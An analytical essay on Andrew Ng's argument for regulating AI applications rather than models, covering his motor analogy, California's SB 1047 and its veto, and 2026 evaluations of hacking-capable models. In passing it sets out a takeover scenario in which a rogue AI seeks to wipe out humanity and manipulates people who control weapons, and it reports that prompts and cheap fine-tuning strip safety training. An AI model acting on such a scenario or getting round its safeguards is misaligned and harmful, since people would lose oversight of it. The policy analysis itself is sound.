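# "Regulate applications, not technology": Andrew Ng's argument against regulating AI model development

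## Ng's argument and the electric motor

"Regulate applications, not technology" is the position that the law should govern what companies and individuals do with artificial intelligence, not the building of general-purpose AI systems. Its best-known advocate is Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online course company Coursera. Ng also runs AI Fund, which builds and finances AI startups, so he has a business interest in the outcome, as do most people on either side of the dispute.

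A *model* is a trained AI system before anyone builds it into a product. An *application* is a technology built into something for a particular purpose, such as a program that helps doctors diagnose disease. The *developer* trains the model and the *deployer* uses it in a product or service; OpenAI, which trains its own models and runs ChatGPT on them, is both. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. A *use rule* is a legal duty or penalty that applies to a particular use of AI or to the person who misuses it. A *model rule* applies to a model because of its size or abilities, whatever its use. Many model rules rely on a *compute threshold*, the amount of calculation used in training above which the duty applies.

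### From motor to blender

On 6 December 2023 Ng took part in a US Senate forum on the risks of AI, one of a series that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted with three colleagues. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) gives his argument in full, beginning with Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor. The motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car that uses it is an application. Motors have so many uses that a regulator who looks at the motor alone has no definite benefits or harms to weigh. For a blender, a regulator can list the benefits and the ways it might injure people, then write rules that preserve the benefits and reduce the injuries.

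In Ng's account, AI does for intellectual work what electric motors do for physical work. A trained model that a company is still testing in its datacentre, with no outside users, is technology, "essentially a piece of math". Once engineers use it to build a program for medical diagnosis, that program is an application and can be judged under the law.

The argument is that harm depends on how a tool is used, and nobody, including a regulator, can list all the uses of a general tool in advance. A rule for the tool itself will therefore burden harmless uses or miss harmful ones, and probably both.

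Ng's definition, though, contains two tests that can give different answers. One is whether the system has reached any end user, and the other is whether somebody has built it for a particular purpose. A blender passes both tests, and a motor still in its crate fails both. A general-purpose chatbot has end users, possibly hundreds of millions of them, but no particular purpose. Ng resolves that case by stipulating that chat systems are applications. An open-weight model is harder to classify, because its developer has released it to the public in the state that Ng calls technology, and the "application" may be whatever a member of the public uses it for.

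### Horsepower and reach

Ng uses the same reasoning to argue against compute thresholds. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ng compared this to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender. Ng grants that the larger motor can do more damage, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, drive machinery in a bioweapons lab or power an armed drone. Likewise, both small and large models can give bad medical advice, generate disinformation or control weapons. Ng concludes that governments should regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors.

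These examples show that a small motor can be dangerous, but not that size is uninformative about danger. Ng's own concession that people can build more dangerous things with large motors suggests that it is informative. A compute threshold picks out models that deserve a closer look, and it can be worth having even if some dangerous small models fall below it. When Ng argued in October 2023 that big technology companies were spreading fear to escape open-source competition, Elon Musk replied that the risk lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars and not in "some startup in a garage", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. If Musk is right, a high enough threshold would address the risk while sparing the small firms that Ng wants to protect. One dispute over SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models, was whether legislators could set the threshold that high and keep it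 there.

Ng supports regulating AI applications. He wants medical devices and self-driving cars to be safe, lending software not to discriminate, and social media rules to respect free speech while limiting foreign disinformation. He also wants requirements to increase with an application's risk, which he judges partly by the application's nature and partly by its *reach*, the number of people who use it. He thinks a company whose chatbot serves 100 million people should disclose more than a research project with 100 testers. He cites OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, which places stricter requirements on large employers, and adds that companies with many users can usually afford to comply. Ng backs a bill to open social media platforms to outside researchers and proposes extending it to any company that delivers content to a large audience. He would also give more money to agencies such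 as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a mandate to work out realistic disaster scenarios and estimate their odds.

That is a substantial programme, and it weakens the horsepower argument because reach is also only a proxy for harm. A service with a dozen users may do more harm than one with 100 million. Since both measures are imperfect, Ng's objection to compute thresholds has to be that reach tracks harm better than compute does. That seems right for disinformation or a biased lending program, where the damage grows with the audience, but wrong for help with a weapon, where a single capable user may be enough to cause the harm.

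### One in ten million

How much that last case matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Ng thinks one is very unlikely. His argument depends more on this premise than on the comparison with the electric motor. In *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*, a public conversation on 7 April 2023, he and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, discussed a proposal to stop training the largest models for six months. Ng agreed with LeCun that governments should leave research alone, with one exception. He thought biologists had been right to agree on containment measures for recombinant DNA research when they met at Asilomar, California, in 1975, because a new pathogen could escape from a laboratory and infect people. He rejected the comparison with AI only because he saw no realistic prospect of an AI "escape". Ng therefore accepts restraints on research that could itself cause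 a disaster before anyone applies it.

The Senate statement puts a number on the premise. Ng proposes to estimate such risks by listing the steps that would have to occur, giving each a probability and multiplying. The worked example is human extinction through an AI takeover within a hundred years:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng's estimate is below 0.1 percent, on the ground that current systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm.
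- The other leading AI systems fail to notice it, or fail to raise the alarm and stop it: below 1 percent.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for instance access to nuclear weapons or the skill to manipulate the people who control them: below 1 percent.

The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per century. At that rate, the expected wait for extinction from this cause would be about a billion years. Ng called the calculation a hypothetical illustration of the method and admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable, but he believed the true risk was "vanishingly small".

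Estimating the risk this way is better than describing it with adjectives, but the result is weak evidence of how large the risk is. It covers only one route to extinction, in which a single leading AI system attacks humanity while the others defend against it. A full estimate would also have to include people using AI to kill on purpose, several systems failing together, and every disaster short of extinction.

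The three inputs are guesses, and making each one ten times larger would raise the result a thousandfold, to 1 in 10,000. Multiplying them is also valid only if each later figure is the chance of that step *given* that the earlier ones have happened. Leading developers train their models in similar ways, so if one top system has gone badly wrong, the others may be poor guards against it, and 1 percent looks low. The reason behind the first figure has a similar weakness, because it describes the systems of 2023 while the estimate covers a century.

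Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the risk much higher than Ng does. In September 2026 he gave a personal estimate that AI has a greater than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within the next decade (Fortune, 2026). Ng's three steps would give 10 percent if each had a probability of about 46 percent. Hubinger's figure is also a judgement, and Ng's warning that people overestimate vivid, improbable dangers applies to it. But the estimates of these two informed people differ by six orders of magnitude, which is a reason to distrust any policy that works only if one of them is right.

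Ng discusses two other dangers without giving numbers. One is that AI will find security holes in software. Ng expects this to favour defenders, because they can patch the holes they find, except in unequal contests, such as a nation state with advanced AI attacking a regional bank. The other is bioweapons. Ng thinks the difficulty of laboratory work protects us, just as winning an Olympic medal remains very difficult even though ChatGPT can tell you how to do it. He adds that pharmaceutical companies would probably be producing cheap new cures before a terrorist group could make a pathogen, which would serve as a warning. Both arguments depend on what models can do, so later developments could prove them wrong.

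### LeCun's printing press and Perault's hammer

LeCun held a version of the position before Ng's statement. In 2021 he told the news agency AFP that he generally preferred to regulate a particular application rather than a technology, according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). In the April 2023 conversation he favoured regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development, which he thought would only reduce the knowledge needed to make AI safer. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reported that he told the Financial Times that October that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". He also accused those who wanted it of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they bind.

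LeCun draws the line in a different place from Ng. In the same April conversation, he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development and said that governments should step in where products endanger public safety, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft. Drug makers need approval before they sell anything, so a frontier model could fall on the regulated side of LeCun's line on public release, while Ng would still ask what somebody had built with it. LeCun was milder still in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), given on Meta's behalf to the Senate intelligence committee that September. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

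His deeper reason is political. In a June 2026 keynote at the United Nations, transcribed by Belshaw (2026) in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun argued that AI assistants will soon mediate nearly all the information people receive, and that democracy and cultural diversity will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies own them. Open models are his remedy. He called the dangers of open access "very widely overstated" and likened limits on it to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. Ng worries about big companies too, mainly because they stifle competition and innovation. For LeCun, wide access is close to an end in itself, so he could keep defending open models at a level of risk that would make Ng hesitate. He thinks the actual risk is far lower than that. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported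 that he was not worried about extinction at all.

Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault (2025) bases his argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* on legal history. He points out that Congress encouraged the early internet without placing duties on its underlying protocols: TCP/IP, which carries data between computers, HTTP for websites and SMTP for email. The law instead held people responsible for illegal acts they committed with those tools. Similarly, someone who attacks another person with a hammer goes to court, but no separate body of law dictates how hammers are made. Perault adds that startups cannot afford the lawyers that model rules would require, and that such rules do not directly help victims of fraud, which is illegal with or without AI. He would focus on enforcement instead, for example by training prosecutors to build cases that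 involve AI.

The law regulates a blender's manufacturer, often before sale, but it punishes someone who attacks with a hammer only after the injury. Perault's version of the argument is therefore narrower than Ng's. He relies chiefly on existing law and would add new law only where evidence of a risk justifies the cost, while Ng wants new disclosure duties for large platforms now. Punishment afterwards works tolerably when the culprit can be found and society can absorb the harm, as is true of hammers. According to *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode from Perault's firm, a16z, lawmakers should concentrate on harmful uses *until* they better understand AI's marginal risks, the dangers it adds to those that existing tools already pose. Perault's case doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk, but it does require those added risks to stay modest while the evidence comes in.

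### The law on motors

Governments do regulate motors. The US Energy Policy Act of 1992 set minimum efficiencies for common industrial motors of 1 to 200 horsepower. A 2019 European Union regulation did the same for most motors between 0.12 and 1,000 kilowatts, with its strictest requirement for those from 75 to 200 kilowatts. European safety law on low-voltage equipment also applies to motors, and another directive covers motors and other equipment for use in explosive atmospheres. Similarly, the US Federal Communications Commission limits the radio interference that computers may emit, whatever their owners use them for.

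Motors are themselves regulated, and some of the rules vary with a motor's power, so "not motors" is wrong if taken literally. But these rules mostly address wasted electricity, electric shock and overheating, which are risks that a motor brings to any machine containing it and are cheapest to deal with at the factory. No rule caps a motor's power because a buyer might use it in an armed drone. The directive on explosive atmospheres applies according to where the motor is used, much as Ng would want. Efficiency standards are also far less burdensome than the developer licensing Ng fears, so their existence is not an argument for licensing.

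The law on motors supports a more limited principle than Ng's, that governments should regulate a component when its hazard is present in every use and its maker is best placed to fix it. Whether AI models have hazards of that kind is a factual question that an analogy with motors can't resolve. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, and may have no way to find a fault that the developer missed. This is at least some reason to think the developer should do part of the work of finding and fixing faults.

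Ng still held this position in September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry was stoking them to win publicity and shape regulation, as it had earlier in the AI boom. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, noted that this closely followed his 2023 statement that large companies hyped fear to "pull up the ladder" behind them. Ng was responding to a wave of public alarm that began on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused former employers of gambling with people's lives in a post that reached 150 million views. Ng saw the alarm as a campaign, but Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had examined the posts that followed Coxon's and found imitation rather than coordination. Companies may well profit from fear of their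 own products, but a researcher who quits and denounces them doesn't fit that explanation well, and the companies' motives don't affect any of the three probabilities in Ng's estimate.

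## The fight over California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have placed duties on the developers of the largest AI models regardless of how those models were later used. The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, the legislature approved an amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Ng opposes this kind of rule, which regulates models rather than applications, and he argued against the bill with an analogy to the electric motor. How well the analogy fits depends on what the bill required, which changed considerably over the summer.

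### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by *fine-tuning* a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the two compute thresholds. The dollar thresholds would rise with inflation, and only the legislature could otherwise change them.

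The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harm of comparable gravity. The $500 million was a threshold for the harm developers had to plan for, not a sum they would owe. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

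Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities. The shutdown requirement applied only to training and to copies that the developer controlled. The developer also had to publish the plan, with trade secrets removed. Before release, it had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

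The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the first fine could be no more than $10 million. Fines required a violation that had injured someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Injunctions did not require harm, so a judge could have ordered a developer to write a missing safety plan before anything went wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the attorney general's power too narrowly, saying the office could not sue until critical harm had happened or was imminent.

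Ng first attacked the bill before most of this wording existed. The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) relied on "hazardous capability", a model's ability to help cause one of the listed disasters in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. A committee rewrote that part later in June, and the August amendments changed the standard of care and the penalties.

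| | Text of 5 June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|
| Central test | Does the model have a "hazardous capability"? | Does it pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm? |
| What the developer owes | "Reasonable assurance" | Reasonable care |
| Yearly filing | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Fines | For any violation, from 2026 | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
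| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | For any violation |
| When someone who fine-tunes a model takes over its developer's duties | Above 25 percent of the original training compute | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million |

### Ng's motor makers

Ng's June letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), focuses on the bill's "hazardous capability" provision. He wrote that it might make the builders of large models liable if somebody used one to do, say, $500 million in damage, and that no builder could ensure this would never happen. He compared it to a law that held motor makers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm. He argued that motor makers would then close, or make motors too tiny to be useful for most purposes. Such a law might prevent some guided bombs, but we would also lose blenders, electric vehicles and dialysis machines.

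Ng supported the comparison by arguing that nobody has found a way to stop people from adapting an AI model to harmful ends, just as nobody can build a motor that cannot do harm. Users can bypass closed models' safety training with carefully written prompts, and he knew of no defence against someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove that training.

In July, Ng criticized the bill as vague in a letter opening *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, an issue of his education company's newsletter, The Batch. He objected that developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, the "nature and magnitude" of harms on which leading researchers disagree. A jury might decide years later that precautions that had seemed reasonable were unreasonable. He also objected to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, which could charge developers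 fees and lower the fine-tuning threshold until small teams needed auditors. Big companies would lobby it, while open-source contributors, who often have no revenue, could not afford the lawyers. The same issue disclosed that Ng sat on Amazon's board. The bill would have required Amazon's cloud business to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model.

Some of these complaints were sound when he made them. The July text covered fine-tuning without setting a minimum cost, so a regulator could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold to reach small teams as computing became cheaper. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum, dropped the perjury clause and abolished the Division. The board that would have overseen the Division grew from five members to nine and would approve new thresholds. The final text barred board members from having a financial interest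 in any company the board regulated.

### The investors' campaign

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) publicly opposed the bill from June. Its open letter predicted a "chilling effect" on investment and small business as well as on open-source AI, according to Goldman (2024) in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. The firm had money at stake. In its 2 August letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), it reported over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

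Much of that letter makes Ng's case in legal terms. Federal law already bans bioweapons and large cyberattacks, so a16z saw little to gain from a law aimed at AI technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct". But a law against bioweapons punishes the person who makes one and gives a developer no reason to check whether its model would help. a16z's stronger point was that American technology law usually takes effect when a company deploys a product to consumers, while SB 1047 would bind a developer that never sold its model. a16z was right about this difference, which was what was new in the bill.

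The firm also argued that the thresholds would soon catch startups. It compared them with 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", which would apply to a modern smartphone. The comparison would hold for a threshold set only in operations, but a model also had to cost $100 million, so the bill would stop covering some models as computing got cheaper. As evidence that models were already coming within the bill's scope, a16z named three that had used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and these three were trained from scratch. The threshold for such models was 10²⁶, and Wiener had written a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached it.

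One prominent critic's opposition also encouraged others to oppose the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune (2024) that the bill would hold the original developer liable for misuse and that no developer could predict every use. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that she was reportedly building her own AI startup. According to *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of a16z's campaign, Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi cited Li in opposing the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi when it asked for a veto.

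LeCun objected to the forecast behind the bill. In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign it, citing biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to speak about AI risk, endorsed their letter. LeCun replied that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he attributed to inexperience and to "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", VentureBeat reported. If he was right, the bill was premature, but that gives no reason to exempt models from regulation once they have those abilities.

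### Misuse or carelessness?

Ng's imaginary law makes the motor manufacturer pay whenever anyone does harm with a motor. Neither version of SB 1047 did that.

The June text exempted a developer from most of the duties if it could give reasonable assurance that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to one. Other developers had to put reasonable safeguards in place and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. The text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". A developer that had taken these steps would not have broken the law merely because a criminal found a way past them.

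Ng was still right to find the definition severe. It counted a capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Developers of highly capable open-weight models cannot prevent others from fine-tuning them, so they might never have qualified for the exemption. The June text also allowed fines when nobody had been hurt, so a developer could have been fined for inadequate paperwork alone. This standard of care would have been a real burden on developers, but it fell far short of making them liable for every misuse.

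The August text required developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. In judging whether a developer had done so, a court would consider the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A comparable law for motors would require the makers of a few enormous, very expensive ones to test them and take sensible precautions against a short list of disasters, which seems unlikely to close the motor industry.

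Ng's remaining worry is about hindsight. Brookings replies that courts have hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care and that negligence law already applies to AI developers. Both are true, but a developer can't learn from cases about cars and ladders how much testing is enough for a new model. The comparison with other developers would have helped by directing the court to the practice of the time. Some uncertainty would have remained, as it does for anyone who sells a new kind of product.

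The two sides also disputed whether the bill added any liability. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), his July letter to the two firms, Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model, large or small, could already sue its developer. SB 1047, he wrote, let only the attorney general sue, and only if a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. This understated the bill, which at that point allowed fines even when no harm had occurred. a16z answered that the bill did expand liability, because contracts between developers and users usually block negligence claims for purely financial loss. The firm was right that the fines and the duties before release were new, but the rule it cited concerns money lost between parties to a contract. It would do little to protect a developer whose model had helped kill people outside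 the contract.

### What the law asks of component makers

In product-liability cases, American courts have long had to decide when the maker of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product. Under the rule Florida courts apply, the maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. For example, a company that sells a sound motor to a blender factory is not liable for a badly designed blade guard, but it may be liable if the motor catches fire or if its engineers helped design the guard.

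The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to an AI model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with characters on the chatbot app Character A.I. She sued both the company behind the app, which two former Google engineers had founded, and Google, as the maker of a component. Google argued that none of its own technology was in the app.

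The court said her claim would fail if she meant only that the app used technology similar to what Google had already made public, because Google would then have supplied no component. But she also alleged that the model underneath the app "was invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property to the design, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips Google provided through its cloud service. She alleged that the model was defective because it imitated a human being too well. On 21 May 2025 the court held that these allegations, if true, were enough for the claim to go forward. It had not yet examined any evidence, and a Google spokesperson told Law360, for *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

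Component law is therefore consistent with Ng's view that a supplier is not responsible for everything people do with its product, but it has no general exemption for technology as opposed to applications. The order leaves open-weight developers in an uncertain position. Publishing research that others imitate does not make a company a component maker, but a developer that releases weights has supplied the component itself. The case concerned a grieving family and a consumer app, so it did not raise the question of whether a model would be defective if it helped someone build a weapon.

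SB 1047 went further than this body of law because it applied before there was a finished product or a victim. But it covered a much narrower range of harms, limited to a few kinds of catastrophe, while Garcia could sue over a single death.

### Models that others modify

Open-weight models were the hardest case for the bill's supporters. Li had warned that a compulsory "kill switch" would deter people from building on models that somebody might later turn off. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, assured the open-source community that developers would have to shut down only models they controlled. The bill's wording did not fully support this, because it exempted derivatives outside a developer's control but not copies of "a covered model". The August text closed that gap, which resolved the kill-switch objection.

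The duty of care was a more serious difficulty. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argued that the bill's effect depended on the difference between *deploying* a model in a service and *releasing* its weights, terms the June draft did not define. It argued that the draft would cover hardly any large models, and that a version that did cover them would block all large open-source ones. The final text resolved the ambiguity by covering any model a developer made available for "foreseeably public" use, which includes publishing the weights.

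*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from the campaign for the bill, explained that a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked the specified dangerous abilities. Publishing a model that had those abilities would probably have been unlawful, even with safeguards. Brookings reports that a determined person can remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a developer that knew this could hardly claim that relying on them was reasonable care.

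Both sides accepted that fact and drew opposite conclusions from it. Ng thought it unfair to demand a defence if none exists. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, replied in Bengio (2024) that he had supported open source all his life but did not consider it an end in itself. The motor is a poor guide here, because a manufacturer can recall a dangerous motor, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The decision to publish is therefore the last moment at which anyone can prevent the harm. That favours Bengio's side for any model that would help someone kill large numbers of people. It does not justify much caution about other models, though developers afraid of a lawsuit might have been cautious about those too. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, shared the bill's aim of accountability but told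 Goldman that coalitions of researchers and public bodies also train large models, with no product to sell. Those coalitions would have faced the same duties as OpenAI.

The drafting was also as confusing as Ng said. Read literally, the final definition of a modified copy covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the $2.50 fine-tuning. Another clause required the safety plan to address later modifications of every kind, so the drafting error might not have mattered in court, but a developer's lawyers would have had to argue about it.

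Bengio also argued that we already regulate cars, electrical appliances and houses for safety. These are all applications in Ng's sense, and he would regulate them too, so the comparison does not rebut his argument. Wiener had a better reply when critics told him to legislate against harmful uses instead. He told Goldman that California was already considering separate bills on deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, and that "you can't do everything in one bill". A state can regulate both uses and models, so Ng's case for regulating uses is not by itself a case against regulating models.

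### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. This is almost exactly Ng's argument, with deployments in place of applications such as his blender. It works well for lending or medicine, where the setting shows how much is at stake, but less well for the harms the bill listed. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home, and no regulator would class a home as a high-risk environment.

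Newsom's other reason was that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. Ng had also said that small models can do harm, when he compared compute thresholds to regulating motors by horsepower. But he concluded that governments should leave models alone, while Newsom's point could as easily support a rule that covers more of them. It also implies that a model itself can be dangerous, which Ng denies. A legislature would have trouble writing any bill that satisfied both of Newsom's reasons, because it would have to focus on how models are used rather than on the models themselves, while also covering more models.

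"We won!" Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024), thanking LeCun, Li, the investor Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado of a16z, among others. He called the bill's requirements "security theater" and quoted with approval Newsom's complaint that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not quote the surrounding sentences, in which Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. Newsom promised to work with the legislature on another approach, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law covering the same companies.

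## Hacking-capable models in 2026: can a model be dangerous before it is applied?

Ng's case against regulating models depends on the premise that safety is not a property of models. He takes this premise from *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails somebody a link to a harmful web page. The email itself is ordinary, perhaps a note about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

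Narayanan and Kapoor think the same holds for bioweapons, because most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general biology. They conclude that defences belong mainly "downstream", where attackers use what a model produces. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Safety engineers also judge risk in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. They also give the real example of a flat electric motor for cars, which a carmaker might fit to every wheel or only to the rear axle. Analysing the motor for every possible layout was harder than analysing one actual car. This supports Ng, but the difficulty comes from covering every use, which a regulator worried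 about one use, such as breaking into computers, doesn't have to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted models tested, to give early warning of new hacking abilities. They wanted outsiders to do the testing because a developer that found such an ability and could not prevent its misuse would have to admit to releasing the model anyway. They also thought that, morally, developers should bear some of the cost of misuse, but they saw no legal way to make them do so.

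The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. If he is right, Ng needs a separate argument for each kind of harm. Hacking is a good one to check because Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk.

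### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for a way to take over a computer remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

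In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers had its models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, or *exploits*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to do this, and the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

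The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos Preview expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished in 6. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

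AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network still had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI's customers encounter.

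The Firefox experiment counts against the premise that safety is not a model property. The flaws and the task stayed the same while the model changed, so the difference in what an attacker could do came from the model. Whether anyone gets hurt still depends on who uses it. A security team and a criminal can make identical requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model has trouble telling them apart. But a government can reduce the danger by restricting models' hacking ability or by controlling who can use it, and either approach may impose requirements on the developer.

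### Ng's "legitimate risk"

Mythos changed Ng's assessment. He responded to a new White House executive order in a June letter, *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (Ng, 2026). He wrote that attackers, including nation states, might exploit flaws before defenders had the resources to fix them. He called this "a legitimate risk", unlike the "science-fiction narratives" behind earlier lobbying, and wanted governments to keep the period of danger short. He found it "helpful and reasonable" that the order invited frontier developers to share their models with the government voluntarily and work with it on cybersecurity.

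Voluntary sharing does not regulate models, but it is useful only if officials can learn something about a model's dangers without waiting to see what people build with it. Ng used the analogy of an electric motor to argue that they can't. He now seems to object less to examining models than to compelling developers to cooperate.

Ng compares compulsory AI regulation to the rules on hair braiding. Many American states require hundreds of hours of training before someone may braid hair for money, although the worst likely outcome is lice or an infection. Ng would rather have no regulation of hair braiding than that much. Few people would disagree, but the example is persuasive because the risk is tiny, and Ng had just explained why the risk from hacking-capable models isn't tiny.

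He still expects defenders to gain in the end, and Carlini and colleagues agree. They recall similar fears about fuzzers, which are programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers are now standard defensive tools.

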